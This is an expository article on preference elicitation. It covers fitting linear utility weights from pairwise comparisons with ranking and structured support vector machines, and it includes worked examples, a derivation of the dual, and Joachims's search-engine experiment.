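# Learning a linear utility from ranked examples with support vector methods

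## What is being learned, and from what kind of answers

A utility function assigns a number to each option, and a person prefers the option with the higher number. Hardly anyone can write down their own utility function, so the field of preference elicitation estimates it from questions people can answer. In one standard method, a person looks at two options and names the better one. Each answer becomes a linear inequality on a set of unknown weights, and a quadratic program (which minimizes a quadratic expression under linear constraints) picks weights that satisfy the inequalities with as much room to spare as possible. The idea of leaving room comes from the support vector machine, a method for sorting examples into two classes.

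Marketing researchers fit utilities of this kind to customers' choices between products. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) fitted them to people's views on what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) point out that the reward models developers use to train chatbots are also learned from comparisons.

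### Why people compare instead of scoring

A score seems more useful than a comparison, because a rating from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, a comparison can take only two, and ratings can be sorted to produce comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether this holds when people give the answers. They set seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site, including guessing ages from photographs and judging the relevance of search results, and gave each task to 100 people. Some people entered numbers, while others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger or better one. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors, or disagreements between people in the two tasks without a right answer.

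Direct comparisons had the lower error rate in all seven tasks. The gap was small for rating advertising taglines (29% against 31%) and large for estimating distances between cities (17% against 46%). People also finished the comparison version faster in every task, though some of the time saved probably comes from answering once per pair instead of once per item. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting, so the sorting argument fails.

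Later work mostly agrees. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by comparing them and by rating them. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, and comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. Raters in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also agreed more when they compared. In a very small survey in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing was about 60% faster, but whether it made raters agree more depended on the rater and the kind of painting. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) add in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* that a person's scores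 change with their mood, which makes scores less reliable over time.

Still, a comparison yields at most one bit of information. Shah and colleagues found that, as answers accumulate, the best achievable error shrinks at the same rate for both kinds of answer, so comparisons give lower error only where their noise is low enough. They advise collecting a few answers of each kind on items with known values before choosing between them.

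Sometimes comparisons are the only answers available. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, Joachims wanted to train a search engine on its users' clicks. If a user skips the second link and clicks the third, that is some evidence that the third looked better than the second. It does not show that the third page was good, since the user may never have scrolled down to a better one.

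### What a linear utility assumes

The feature vector of an option x, written φ(x), is the list of numbers that describes it. The weight vector w holds one unknown number per feature, which sets how much that feature counts. The utility of x is their product, feature by feature, added up:

u(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)

In the simplest case, the utility is additive, meaning that it is a sum of one term per attribute. Zilberstein and colleagues described a transplant system by six features, including the years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and the miles a heart travels, and scaled each so that higher is better. The average weights across 26 people were 0.37 for life years, 0.28 for waiting-list survival and 0.04 for miles.

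Using those weights requires a strong assumption, that the exchange rate between two features is always the ratio of their weights. A gain of 0.1 on the life-years scale makes up for a loss of about 0.13 on the waiting-list scale, whether waiting-list survival is excellent or very poor. The value of one feature also cannot depend on the level of another, so separate weights for "balcony" and "sun" cannot express that a balcony is worth more in a sunny flat than in a dark one.

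Changing the features solves this. A feature that equals 1 only for flats with both a balcony and sun gives the pair its own weight. Features can also be squares of attributes. Srinivasan and Shocker (1973), in *Linear Programming Techniques for Multidimensional Analysis of Preferences*, assumed that a person has an ideal point, say a room temperature of a degrees, and likes options less the further they lie from it. A penalty of v(z − a)² on temperature z expands to vz² − 2vaz + va². The last term is the same for every option, and the rest is linear in the features z² and z. So the utility has to be linear in the features but can be as nonlinear as one likes in the raw attributes. However, each extra feature adds another unknown weight to estimate from the answers.

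Some concerns cannot be expressed as features of a single option. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of someone who wants a decision rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately. That person cannot settle one case without knowing how the rule decides the others, and a comparison of two outcomes in one case does not provide that information. Zilberstein and colleagues partly avoid this problem by making the whole system the option. Their participants chose between two profiles of yearly results rather than between two patients, and each profile included the transplant rate of disadvantaged patients as a feature.

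There are two reasons to accept a form as rigid as the linear one. First, Zilberstein and colleagues prove that if utilities can take any form that never decreases as a feature increases, finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of features. Second, the linear form predicts fairly well. After about 40 questions each, their 26 participants each answered ten new random comparisons, and the fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% when pairs that people called too close to decide were excluded. For the thirteen participants who had also explained their choices in words, the linear fit reached 82.3%, while language models that had read both the answers and the explanations reached 79.2% at best. That gap is about four answers in 130, which is too small to show that the linear fit is better, but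 it gives no sign that the linear form was missing much.

### From an answer to a plane

A comparison is one answer stating that option x is better than option y. The options shown so far, with the comparisons made among them, form the archive. If the person's utility is linear and the answer is correct, then w·φ(x) > w·φ(y), which is the same as

w·d > 0, where d = φ(x) − φ(y).

The difference vector d is the features of the preferred option minus those of the other. The method keeps only d from each comparison.

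Suppose two flats are each scored from 0 to 1 on space and quiet. Flat x scores (0.6, 0.7) and flat y scores (0.9, 0.2). The person prefers x, so the difference d = x − y = (−0.3, 0.5) must have a positive weighted sum w·d. Equal weights of 0.5 give w·d = 0.10, which is consistent with the preference. Weights of 0.7 on space and 0.3 on quiet give −0.06, so they are ruled out, as is every pair of positive weights in which space counts more than five thirds as much as quiet.

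Learning a utility is then a yes-or-no classification problem. The points d with w·d = 0 form a plane (a line when there are two features), and the weights predict "x is better" for difference vectors on one side of it and "y is better" for those on the other. The plane must pass through the origin, because swapping the two options turns d into −d and has to reverse the answer. Ge and colleagues use this equivalence to apply a classical result about classification. If the pairs are drawn at random and answered without error, the number of comparisons needed to predict answers to new pairs with a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of features.

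The length of w plays no part in any of this. Multiplying all weights by the same positive number leaves the sign of every w·d as it was, so w and 10w rank all options alike. Joachims pictures w as an arrow that orders options by how far along it they lie; in a drawing with four points, one arrow gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and another gives 2, 3, 1, 4. Only the direction counts, which leaves one fewer unknown than there are features. Researchers fix the length by convention. Zilberstein and colleagues make the weights sum to 1, whereas the support vector method asks for w·d to be at least 1, and Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser, in *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*, remark that any other positive number would do. (Length does acquire a meaning under the Bradley–Terry model, where it governs how consistently a person answers.)

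Adding a constant to every utility also leaves the comparisons unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. We therefore cannot tell from comparisons alone whether a person thinks all the options are excellent or all of them are awful. Zhao and colleagues needed scores on a five-point scale, so they used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on to anchor the comparison-based ranking to that scale. Without these anchors, the average gap between two ways of computing scores from the same comparisons grew from 0.16 to 0.28 points.

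### Three ways to be right

Success can mean predicting the person's next answers, recovering the true weights, or recommending an option whose true utility is close to that of the best one available. Ge and colleagues measure prediction by the share of new pairs that the learned and true utilities order differently, and weight recovery by the distance between the learned and true weight vectors. The usual measure for recommendations is regret, which is the true utility of the best available option minus that of the option the learned weights rank highest.

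A model can predict every answer correctly without recovering the person's weights. Ge and colleagues prove this with an archive in which one option of every pair is better on every feature. For example, one flat in each pair might be both larger and quieter. The person always picks that flat, and any weight vector without negative entries predicts this choice. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) on size and quiet both predict every answer, and a million more such pairs would not distinguish them. But they disagree about a large, noisy flat with features (0.9, 0.2) and a small, quiet one with (0.3, 0.8). The first weights value these flats at 0.83 and 0.35, the second at 0.27 and 0.75. Recommending a flat based on the wrong weights would lower the person's utility by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. A high prediction score is therefore evidence of accuracy only on pairs like those in the test.

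In the other direction, accurate weights guarantee a near-best recommendation. If the absolute errors in the learned weights sum to ε and every feature lies between 0 and 1, each option's utility is off by at most ε. The recommended option's true utility is then at most 2ε below that of the best option, a bound that Flanigan and Si use.

Poorly learned weights may still give good recommendations on average. Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing among five candidates with five features each. When a simulated person was torn or indifferent in a comparison, they tossed a coin, followed the single most important feature, or favored the candidate most like themselves. The learning algorithm had no information about this behavior. The error in the learned weights was 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, but the average regret was only 0.5% to 2.6% of the utility at stake, because a small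 change in the weights mostly swaps options that were nearly tied. On the least favorable set of candidates, however, the regret was 17% to 39%, which is harder to accept in a rule for allocating organs than in choosing a film.

With real people, only prediction can be measured directly, because the other two measures require the true weights. Zilberstein and colleagues report that a heart allocation policy built on their participants' average weights reached 95% of the utility attainable with perfect foresight, against 66% for the current American policy. Those percentages are calculated with the learned weights, so they show how well the policy serves the fitted utility, but not how well that utility represents the participants' preferences. The prediction test gives some indirect evidence that the fit is good. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 91.2% when Zilberstein and colleagues ignored contradictions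 of up to 0.1 in utility, so most of the errors were small.

### Where the method came from

Methods for computing weights from comparisons are older than the support vector machine. Srinivasan and Shocker's ideal-point program belongs to a method that marketing researchers came to know as Linmap. Their companion paper, *Estimating the Weights for Multiple Attributes in a Composite Criterion* (1973), is closer to the plain weighted sum. It uses linear programming to find attribute weights from one expert's paired judgments, and its first application was a measure of managers' success. UTA, which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos presented in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (1982), starts from a person's ranking of some reference options and lets each criterion have its own curve instead of a straight line. In *Constructive Preference Elicitation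 by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (2016), Teso, Passerini and Viappiani count UTA among the pioneering works and still handle contradictory answers in much the same way.

A weakness of UTA, shared by all methods of this family, is that many sets of weights can fit the same answers but may rank new options differently. One later variant chose the utilities that make the smallest gap between ranked options as large as possible.

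Machine learning researchers reached a similar rule through classification. *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer, 1999) showed that learning a ranking reduces to classifying pairs. It represented each pair as a difference of feature vectors and applied the support vector machine to these differences. It also justified preferring a wide gap by showing that, among utilities that fit all the training pairs, the guaranteed limit on errors with new pairs falls as the smallest utility difference grows. In 2002 Joachims applied the same construction to search logs and reported that, after a couple of hundred training examples, it gave better results than Google for a particular group of users. By 2005 the method had returned to marketing, where Evgeniou, Boussios and Zacharia used a support vector machine to estimate individual customers' preferences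 from the products they chose.

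## Writing the comparisons as a quadratic program

When many weight vectors fit the same answers, the support vector method picks the one that is furthest from reversing any of them.

### The shortest weight vector has the widest margin

Suppose the archive holds n comparisons with difference vectors d₁, …, dₙ, and let ‖w‖ be the length of w, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Since only the direction of w matters, we measure how well w satisfies comparison i by w·dᵢ/‖w‖, the distance from the point dᵢ to the plane w·d = 0. The margin is the smallest of these distances, and we look for the w that maximizes it.

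Because the length of w is free, we can choose it so that the smallest w·dᵢ equals exactly 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and widening the margin means shortening w. This gives the hard-margin program:

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to w·dᵢ ≥ 1 for every comparison i.

The program only requires each w·dᵢ to be at least 1, but at the solution the smallest one always equals 1. If all of them were larger, we could scale w down slightly without breaking any constraint. Minimizing half the squared length of w gives the same solution as minimizing the length, and it makes the objective smooth and strictly convex. So if any weights satisfy all the constraints, the program has exactly one solution.

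The program assumes a utility gap of at least 1 for every comparison, whether the two flats are nearly identical or very different. Nearly identical flats have a short difference vector, so w has to be long or point almost along it to reach that gap. Comparisons between similar options therefore tend to shape the weights most. Toubia and colleagues describe the solution as the center of the largest sphere that fits inside the set of weights consistent with the answers. This description is exact only when all the difference vectors have the same length.

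The error limit that Herbrich and colleagues used to justify a wide gap has an exact form. Suppose a utility orders all t training pairs correctly, with a smallest gap of γ. With probability 1 − δ, the share of new pairs it orders wrongly is at most

(2/t) · (k log₂(8et/k) log₂(32t) + log₂(8t/δ)).

Here k is roughly the largest number of options that the permitted utilities could arrange in any order with gaps of γ/8. A wider gap lowers k and therefore the limit. But even with k = 2 and δ = 0.05, the limit stays above 100% until there are about 800 pairs, so the formula is too loose to predict the error after a questionnaire of ordinary length.

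### Three flats

Let flat A score 3 on space and 1 on quiet, so that A = (3, 1), and let B = (1, 2) and C = (2, 0). A person prefers A to B and B to C. The difference vectors are

d₁ = A − B = (2, −1) and d₂ = B − C = (−1, 2),

and the program is to minimize ½(w₁² + w₂²) subject to 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 and −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1.

If only the first constraint existed, the shortest solution would point along d₁, at w = (0.4, −0.2). But then w·d₂ = −0.8, which violates the second constraint. Likewise, the shortest solution to the second constraint alone violates the first. So both constraints must hold with equality, and solving 2w₁ − w₂ = 1 together with −w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 gives w = (1, 1). The utilities of A, B and C are 4, 3 and 2.

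This w has length √2, so the margin is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The weights (2, 3) also rank the flats correctly, with utilities of 9, 8 and 4, but their margin is only 1/√13, or about 0.28. They are close to the point where A and B swap places, which happens when quiet counts twice as much as space. B and C swap when space counts twice as much as quiet. The solution (1, 1) lies midway between these two directions.

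If the person also told us that A is better than C, the solution would not change. That comparison has the difference vector (1, 1), and its gap is already 2.

### Slack and its price

Suppose instead that the person prefers C to A. The new difference vector is (−1, −1), the three vectors add up to zero, and no weights can make all three gaps positive. The hard-margin program then has no solution. We could look for the weights that violate the fewest comparisons, but Joachims points out that this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in reasonable time. The soft-margin program instead lets each constraint fail by an amount ξᵢ, the slack, and charges for it:

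minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to w·dᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

(C is the usual symbol for the weight on slack and is unrelated to flat C.) A comparison with slack between 0 and 1 is in the right order, but with a gap smaller than 1. A comparison in the wrong order has slack above 1. The total slack is therefore never less than the number of comparisons in the wrong order, and the program keeps that number down by penalizing the total slack, which is easy to compute.

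This is the ranking support vector machine, which later papers usually credit to Joachims and to Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999). *Large Margin Rank Boundaries for Ordinal Regression*, by Herbrich and colleagues, is a book chapter that many of those papers date to 2000. The two versions differ in which pairs they compare. Herbrich and colleagues started with options sorted into ordered grades, such as "relevant", "partially relevant" and "irrelevant", and compared every pair from different grades. After fitting the weights, they placed the boundary between neighboring grades halfway between the closest utilities on either side. Joachims had no grades and compared only pages returned for the same search, since a page that should rank first for one query may belong fiftieth for another.

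Shen and Lin (2017), in *Active Sampling of Pairs and Points for Large-scale Linear Bipartite Ranking*, give each pair its own penalty weight in the program. This would let us penalize violations more heavily for answers the person gave with confidence. They also note that entering each pair twice, once as d and once as −d with the opposite label, is redundant because both copies impose the same condition.

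We can also remove the constraints altogether. For any given w, the least slack that comparison i needs is max(0, 1 − w·dᵢ), which is the hinge loss. Substituting it gives

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − w·dᵢ).

In this form the program balances fitting the answers against keeping the weight vector short. Airola, Pahikkala and Salakoski (2010), in *Training linear ranking SVMs in linearithmic time using red-black trees*, write the same objective as the average hinge loss over the n comparisons plus λ‖w‖². The two forms are equivalent when λ = 1/(2Cn), so keeping λ fixed while the archive grows means lowering C. A value of C from a study with hundreds of thousands of comparisons is therefore not a useful guide for an archive of forty.

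For the three flats, swapping the two features swaps the two comparisons, so the best weights are equal and we can write w = (t, t). The objective is then t² + 2C max(0, 1 − t), which is lowest at t = C when C is below 1 and at t = 1 otherwise. With C = 0.5, the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and each comparison has a slack of 0.5. From C = 1 upward, both slacks are zero and the weights match the hard-margin solution. In this symmetric example, lowering C below 1 shortens w without changing its direction. In general, it also changes the direction, because the comparisons that would lengthen w the most are the first to get slack.

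Some researchers penalize ξᵢ² instead of ξᵢ. Chapelle and Harchaoui, in *A Machine Learning Approach to Conjoint Analysis*, do so for conjoint analysis, the marketing technique of inferring what each product feature is worth from people's choices between products. Squaring makes the penalty tiny for small shortfalls and very large for big ones, so one badly wrong answer affects the weights more. For the three flats the solution becomes t = 2C/(1 + 2C), which is 0.67 at C = 1 and 0.95 at C = 10, and never reaches 1. Squaring helps with computation because the squared penalty has no kink and fast solvers can use its slope. The choice seems to matter little for accuracy. Chapelle and Keerthi (2009), in *Efficient algorithms for ranking with SVMs*, found almost the same ranking quality with both penalties on two collections of search results.

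In *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues apply the penalty (1 − w·dᵢ)² even when the gap w·dᵢ is larger than 1. The solution then has a closed form, w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀ1, where the rows of Z are the difference vectors, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. A computer can evaluate it between two questions of a live interview. The drawback is that a gap of 2 gets the same penalty as a gap of 0, so a comparison that the weights already predict by a wide margin can still distort them.

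### The dual program

Every program of this kind has a companion, the dual, which has one unknown per comparison instead of one per feature. To derive it, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each ranking constraint and a multiplier μᵢ ≥ 0 to each condition ξᵢ ≥ 0, and subtract them from the objective:

L = ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ − Σ αᵢ(w·dᵢ − 1 + ξᵢ) − Σ μᵢξᵢ.

At the solution the derivative of L with respect to w is zero, which gives w = Σ αᵢdᵢ. The derivative with respect to ξᵢ is also zero, which gives αᵢ + μᵢ = C, so αᵢ cannot exceed C. Putting both results back into L leaves

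maximize Σ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ dᵢ·dⱼ subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

The learned weight vector w is thus a weighted sum of the difference vectors, and most comparisons may contribute nothing to it. If the gap in a comparison is larger than 1, its αᵢ is zero, and deleting the comparison would leave w unchanged. If the comparison uses slack, its αᵢ equals C, the maximum. If the gap is exactly 1, αᵢ can take any value from 0 to C. The difference vectors with positive αᵢ are the support vectors that give the method its name.

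For the three flats, d₁·d₁ = d₂·d₂ = 5 and d₁·d₂ = −4, so with a high enough C the dual is to maximize

α₁ + α₂ − ½(5α₁² + 5α₂² − 8α₁α₂).

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 5α₁ − 4α₂ = 1 and 5α₂ − 4α₁ = 1, so α₁ = α₂ = 1. Adding the difference vectors with these weights gives (2, −1) + (−1, 2) = (1, 1), the same w as before. The dual objective is 2 − 1 = 1, which equals the primal objective, ½‖w‖² = 1.

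Each multiplier αᵢ also measures how strongly answer i affects the minimum of ½‖w‖². If we required a gap of 1.01 between A and B instead of 1, that minimum would rise by about 0.01 times α₁. Answers with a large αᵢ push the weights to be larger, so they are sensible ones to check with the person.

Because w = Σ αᵢdᵢ, a feature also gets a weight of exactly zero if the compared options never differ on it. If every flat in the archive has a balcony, the weight on balconies is zero however much the person loves them, because the comparisons provide no evidence about balconies.

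The dual in the 1999 conference paper by Herbrich and colleagues also requires the multipliers, each taken with the sign of its pair's label, to add up to zero. In ordinary support vector classification, this condition comes from a threshold term that shifts the separating plane away from the origin. In a ranking, the plane has to pass through the origin, so Chapelle and Harchaoui train without a threshold. If we write every pair with the preferred option first, all the labels are positive and the condition would force every multiplier, and hence w, to zero, so it should be left out.

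### The units of the features

Weights of 1 on space and 1 on quiet contribute equally to the length of w. Whether this is reasonable depends on the units of space and quiet, and changing a unit can change the answer.

Suppose the person has told us only that A is better than C, so the archive holds the single difference vector (1, 1). The shortest w with a gap of 1 is (0.5, 0.5). It gives B a utility of 1.5 and C a utility of 1, so it predicts that the person prefers B to C. If we record space in units a tenth the size, every space score becomes ten times as large. The difference vector is then (10, 1), and the solution is (10, 1)/101. Flat B, now (10, 2), has a utility of 1.01 and flat C, now (20, 0), has 1.98, so the prediction is reversed even though the flats and the person's answer are the same.

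This happens because a feature recorded in large numbers needs only a small weight to produce a gap, and small weights add little to the objective. The comparisons can override this effect. With the two original comparisons, A over B and B over C, the rescaled program returns w = (0.1, 1), and the utilities are again 4, 3 and 2. The two binding constraints determine the two weights, whatever they add to the objective. When there are fewer binding constraints than features, the units affect the result.

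The usual remedy is to scale all features to a similar range before fitting. Joachims converted a page's rank in another search engine to a number between 0 and 1, divided the length of the page's URL by 30, and recorded most other features as 0 or 1. Choosing a common range still involves judgment. If we scale each feature from its worst to its best value among the flats in the archive, we start with the guess that these ranges matter about equally.

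### Weights that cannot be negative

We often know in advance that more of a feature is better, but with a short archive the program can still give that feature a negative weight. From A over B alone, it returns (0.4, −0.2), which penalizes quiet. Adding the constraints w ≥ 0 keeps the program quadratic and changes the answer to (0.5, 0), so quiet no longer affects a flat's score.

In many applications, the weights should also add up to a fixed total, so that people can read them as shares. Inside the program, this constraint can conflict with the required gap of at least 1, which already sets the scale. For the three flats, no non-negative weights that sum to 1 satisfy both comparisons, because the largest gap they can give both is 0.5. It is simpler to fit the weights first and then divide them by their sum. The polyhedral methods that Abernethy and colleagues used as a benchmark fix the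 sum at 100, but they avoid the conflict because they require only w·d ≥ 0. Among the weights that meet the constraints, they choose the "analytic center", the point that maximizes the product of its distances from all the constraints. For the three flats, that point is (50, 50), which has the same direction as the support vector solution.

### Ties and choices from longer lists

A person who calls two options equally good has given us an equation, w·d = 0, instead of an inequality. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Relative Attributes*, included such ties when learning to rank photographs by qualities such as how much a person is smiling. For each tied pair, they required |w·d| ≤ γ and added Cγ² to the objective, along with the squared slack of the ordered pairs. This penalizes a difference between the two utilities without forcing them to be equal.

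We can learn more from an exact tie than from a preference. Suppose A is better than C, and B and C are tied. If the tie holds exactly, −w₁ + 2w₂ = 0, so a unit of space is worth two units of quiet, and the shortest solution is (2/3, 1/3). A preference between B and C would have told us only whether a unit of space is worth more or less than two units of quiet. But people also say "equal" when they mean "too close to bother", which is a good reason to allow the tie some slack.

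When a person picks one option from a list of p, Chapelle and Harchaoui turn the choice into p − 1 comparisons, the chosen option against each of the others. The choice gives no information about the order of the rejected options. The surveys they analyzed offered two to five products at a time. With separate slack for each comparison, a choice from five products has four terms in the objective, so a careless click on that question can distort the fitted utility more than one on a pair. Dividing C by the number of comparisons in each question would even this out. Chapelle and Harchaoui removed questions that people answered with "none of these", since that answer ranks no product above another. They suspect this hurt their method by leaving some people with far fewer answers than others.

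A full ranking of p options can enter the program as p − 1 comparisons between neighbors or as all p(p − 1)/2 pairs. The two are equivalent in the hard-margin program, because if the utilities of neighbors differ by at least 1, those of all other pairs differ by at least 2. With slack, they differ because an option that the person placed far too high violates one or two constraints between neighbors but may violate dozens among all pairs, so the fitted utility shifts much more to accommodate it when all pairs are used.

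### Utilities that are not linear in the attributes

The dual uses the difference vectors only through the products dᵢ·dⱼ. Herbrich and colleagues point out that each of these expands into four products between options:

dᵢ·dⱼ = φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ) − φ(xᵢ)·φ(yⱼ) − φ(yᵢ)·φ(xⱼ) + φ(yᵢ)·φ(yⱼ).

We can therefore replace φ(x)·φ(y) with a kernel, a function K(x, y) that computes the same kind of product for a much longer list of features without writing the list out. For example, with two attributes, K(u, v) = (u·v + 1)² equals the dot product of the feature vectors for u and v, where the vector for u has entries u₁², u₂², √2u₁u₂, √2u₁, √2u₂ and 1. With this kernel, the utility can include the square of each attribute and the product of the two.

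In a simulation, Herbrich and colleagues scattered points over a square and gave each the utility 10(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) plus some noise. By symmetry, no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ can order pairs of these points better than chance. With the kernel above, the ranking method could represent this utility exactly. Trained on 5 to 45 graded points, it made far fewer ordering errors than a support vector classifier with the same kernel that treated the five grades as unrelated classes. A support vector regression that predicted the grades as numbers did about as well as the ranking method. The gain over the classifier therefore came from using the order of the grades, and comparing pairs added little.

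The marketing study by Evgeniou, Boussios and Zacharia, *Generalized Robust Conjoint Estimation*, also allows for highly nonlinear preferences. Kernels take more computing time and often make the utility harder to read. *Large-scale Kernel RankSVM* describes the kernel version as less efficient than the linear one but possibly more accurate. Kernels become attractive when there are too many combinations to add by hand as extra features. Thirty attributes, for example, have 435 pairwise products. Chapelle and Harchaoui recommend a polynomial kernel for interactions between product attributes, but they did not use one in their own experiments.

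### Choosing C

If C is too high, the weights fit even careless answers. If it is too low, the answers barely affect them. Toubia and colleagues describe cross-validation, the standard way to find a value in between. For each candidate value of C, the procedure removes one question from the archive, fits the weights to the remaining answers, predicts the answer to the removed question and records the error. It then puts the question back and repeats these steps for each of the other questions. The value of C with the lowest total error is kept. The error is typically U-shaped when plotted against the balance between fit and length.

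The removed answers must not follow from the ones that remain. Suppose the archive contains A over B, B over C and A over C. If we remove the last, any weights that fit the first two predict it correctly. An archive built from full rankings can therefore look much more predictable than it is, unless we remove all of an option's pairs at once.

Cross-validation also needs more answers than we have for the three flats. If we fit to A over B alone, the weights point along (2, −1) and wrongly predict C over B. If we fit to B over C alone, the weights wrongly predict B over A. Both predictions are wrong at every value of the penalty parameter C, so cross-validation can't help us choose a value.

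The best value of C varies widely between problems. Chapelle and Keerthi found that 0.0001 was best for a collection of medical search results and 0.01 for a collection of web pages, each with hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Other values gave only somewhat worse results. As they varied C by a factor of 100,000, the quality of the top ten results, on a scale where 1 is perfect, stayed between about 0.43 and 0.46 for the medical collection and between 0.26 and 0.32 for the web pages. It is usually enough to try values several times apart, as Joachims did with 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01.

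There may be no time for any of this during an interview. Abernethy and colleagues set λ to 1/n after n questions, where λ multiplies ‖w‖² and the errors are summed, not averaged. In the notation used here, C = n/2, so the program gives the answers more weight as they accumulate. They present this as a workable rule and expect that better ones exist.

### A test on a search engine

Joachims tried the method on his own search engine, Striver, which forwarded each query to five existing engines and re-ranked their combined results. The features described how well a page matched the query, where the other engines had ranked it, and details of its address, such as its country code. He used about 20,000 features, far more than the number of queries he could collect, so the choice among weight vectors depended mostly on the length penalty.

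He first trained the program on 112 of his own queries from October 2001. Besides the comparisons from clicks, he added 50 artificial ones for each clicked page, each placing that page above a randomly chosen candidate. He based these on an assumption about clicked pages rather than user behavior, but they kept the learned ranking close to the original rankings. As the number of training queries grew, the share of held-out comparisons in the wrong order fell to around 10%, well below the error rates of Google and MSNSearch on the same comparisons.

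Predicting clicks does not guarantee better search results, so Joachims then ran a blind test. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used Striver for their ordinary searches, and 260 of their queries served as training data. For about the next two weeks, each results page combined the learned ranking with another one, without showing which ranking had supplied each link. The links were arranged so that a user reading down the page had always seen nearly equal numbers from both.

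| Rival ranking | Queries with more clicks on the learned ranking | Queries with more clicks on the rival | Equal clicks or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 46 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 22 |

All three differences are statistically significant at the 95% level. The learned ranking had an advantage over Google because its features included Google's own ranking, and five engines combined provide more information than one. The comparison with Toprank is more informative because Toprank also merged the five engines' results, but by a fixed rule without learning. Toprank lost by 21 queries to 9, so the learned weights added something beyond the merging. However, the users were a small group with similar interests, and the weights suited them in particular. For example, pages from CiteSeer, a library of scientific papers, received a positive weight of 0.22.

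Joachims could inspect the weights because the utility was linear. The largest, 0.60, was on the similarity between the query and the words in the page's title, and the next, 0.48, was on whether Google ranked the page in its top ten. Long URLs counted against a page. The weights are easy to misread individually when features overlap. A page lost 0.38 if no engine ranked it first and another 0.32 if no engine ranked it in the top ten, so a page outside every top ten lost 0.70 in total.

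## Solving the program when there are too many constraints to list

A person who answers forty questions adds forty constraints to the quadratic program, but two kinds of data add far more. The first is a full ranking of m options, which adds a constraint for each of its m(m − 1)/2 pairs. That is 780 pairs for 40 options and about 131 billion for the 512,000 news articles in a test by Airola and colleagues. The second is an expert's demonstration of a whole plan. An expert who draws a route across a map tells us that it is better than every other route between the same two points. On a grid of 20 by 20 blocks, about 138 billion routes go from the southwest corner to the northeast corner using only north and east moves. Doubling both sides of the grid raises the number to about 10²³.

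Most of these constraints don't affect the answer, because a comparison whose gap is already larger than 1 contributes nothing to w. If we can find the few that matter, we never have to write down the others.

### The structured support vector machine

The structured support vector machine learns from choices among objects made of many parts, such as plans and sentence structures. In *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs*, Joachims, Finley and Yu use it to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech and to build the sentence's parse tree.

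Suppose an expert chose plan xᵢ in situation sᵢ, for n situations. The features of a plan now depend on the situation too, so we write them as a joint feature vector φ(s, x). For a route, they might be the meters of road, grass and steep ground that it crosses on a particular map. The weights are the same on every map, which is why they can rank routes on a map the expert has never seen. Each alternative y in situation i has the difference vector

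dᵢ(y) = φ(sᵢ, xᵢ) − φ(sᵢ, y).

Until now, every comparison needed the same gap of 1. That makes little sense for routes, since some alternatives stray from the expert's route by a few meters and others end in a lake. The structured program therefore uses a loss Δ(xᵢ, y), which is zero for the expert's own plan and larger for worse alternatives, and requires a gap of that size:

minimize ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ ξᵢ subject to w·dᵢ(y) ≥ Δ(xᵢ, y) − ξᵢ for every situation i and every alternative y.

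In this version, C multiplies the average slack instead of the total. All the constraints from one situation share a single slack, equal to the largest shortfall among them. A careless choice therefore counts once, however many alternatives it was supposed to beat.

The average slack is also an upper bound on the average loss of the learned recommendations on the training situations. If the weights rank some plan ŷ above the expert's plan, then w·dᵢ(ŷ) is at most zero, so the constraint for ŷ forces ξᵢ to be at least Δ(xᵢ, ŷ).

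This use of Δ is called margin rescaling. Slack rescaling instead keeps the required gap at 1 and multiplies any shortfall by the alternative's loss: w·dᵢ(y) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ/Δ(xᵢ, y). Take an alternative with a loss of 100 whose utility is 60 below that of the expert's plan. Margin rescaling gives it a slack of 40, while slack rescaling gives it none. So margin rescaling can adjust the weights to further lower the utility of plans that already score too low to be recommended.

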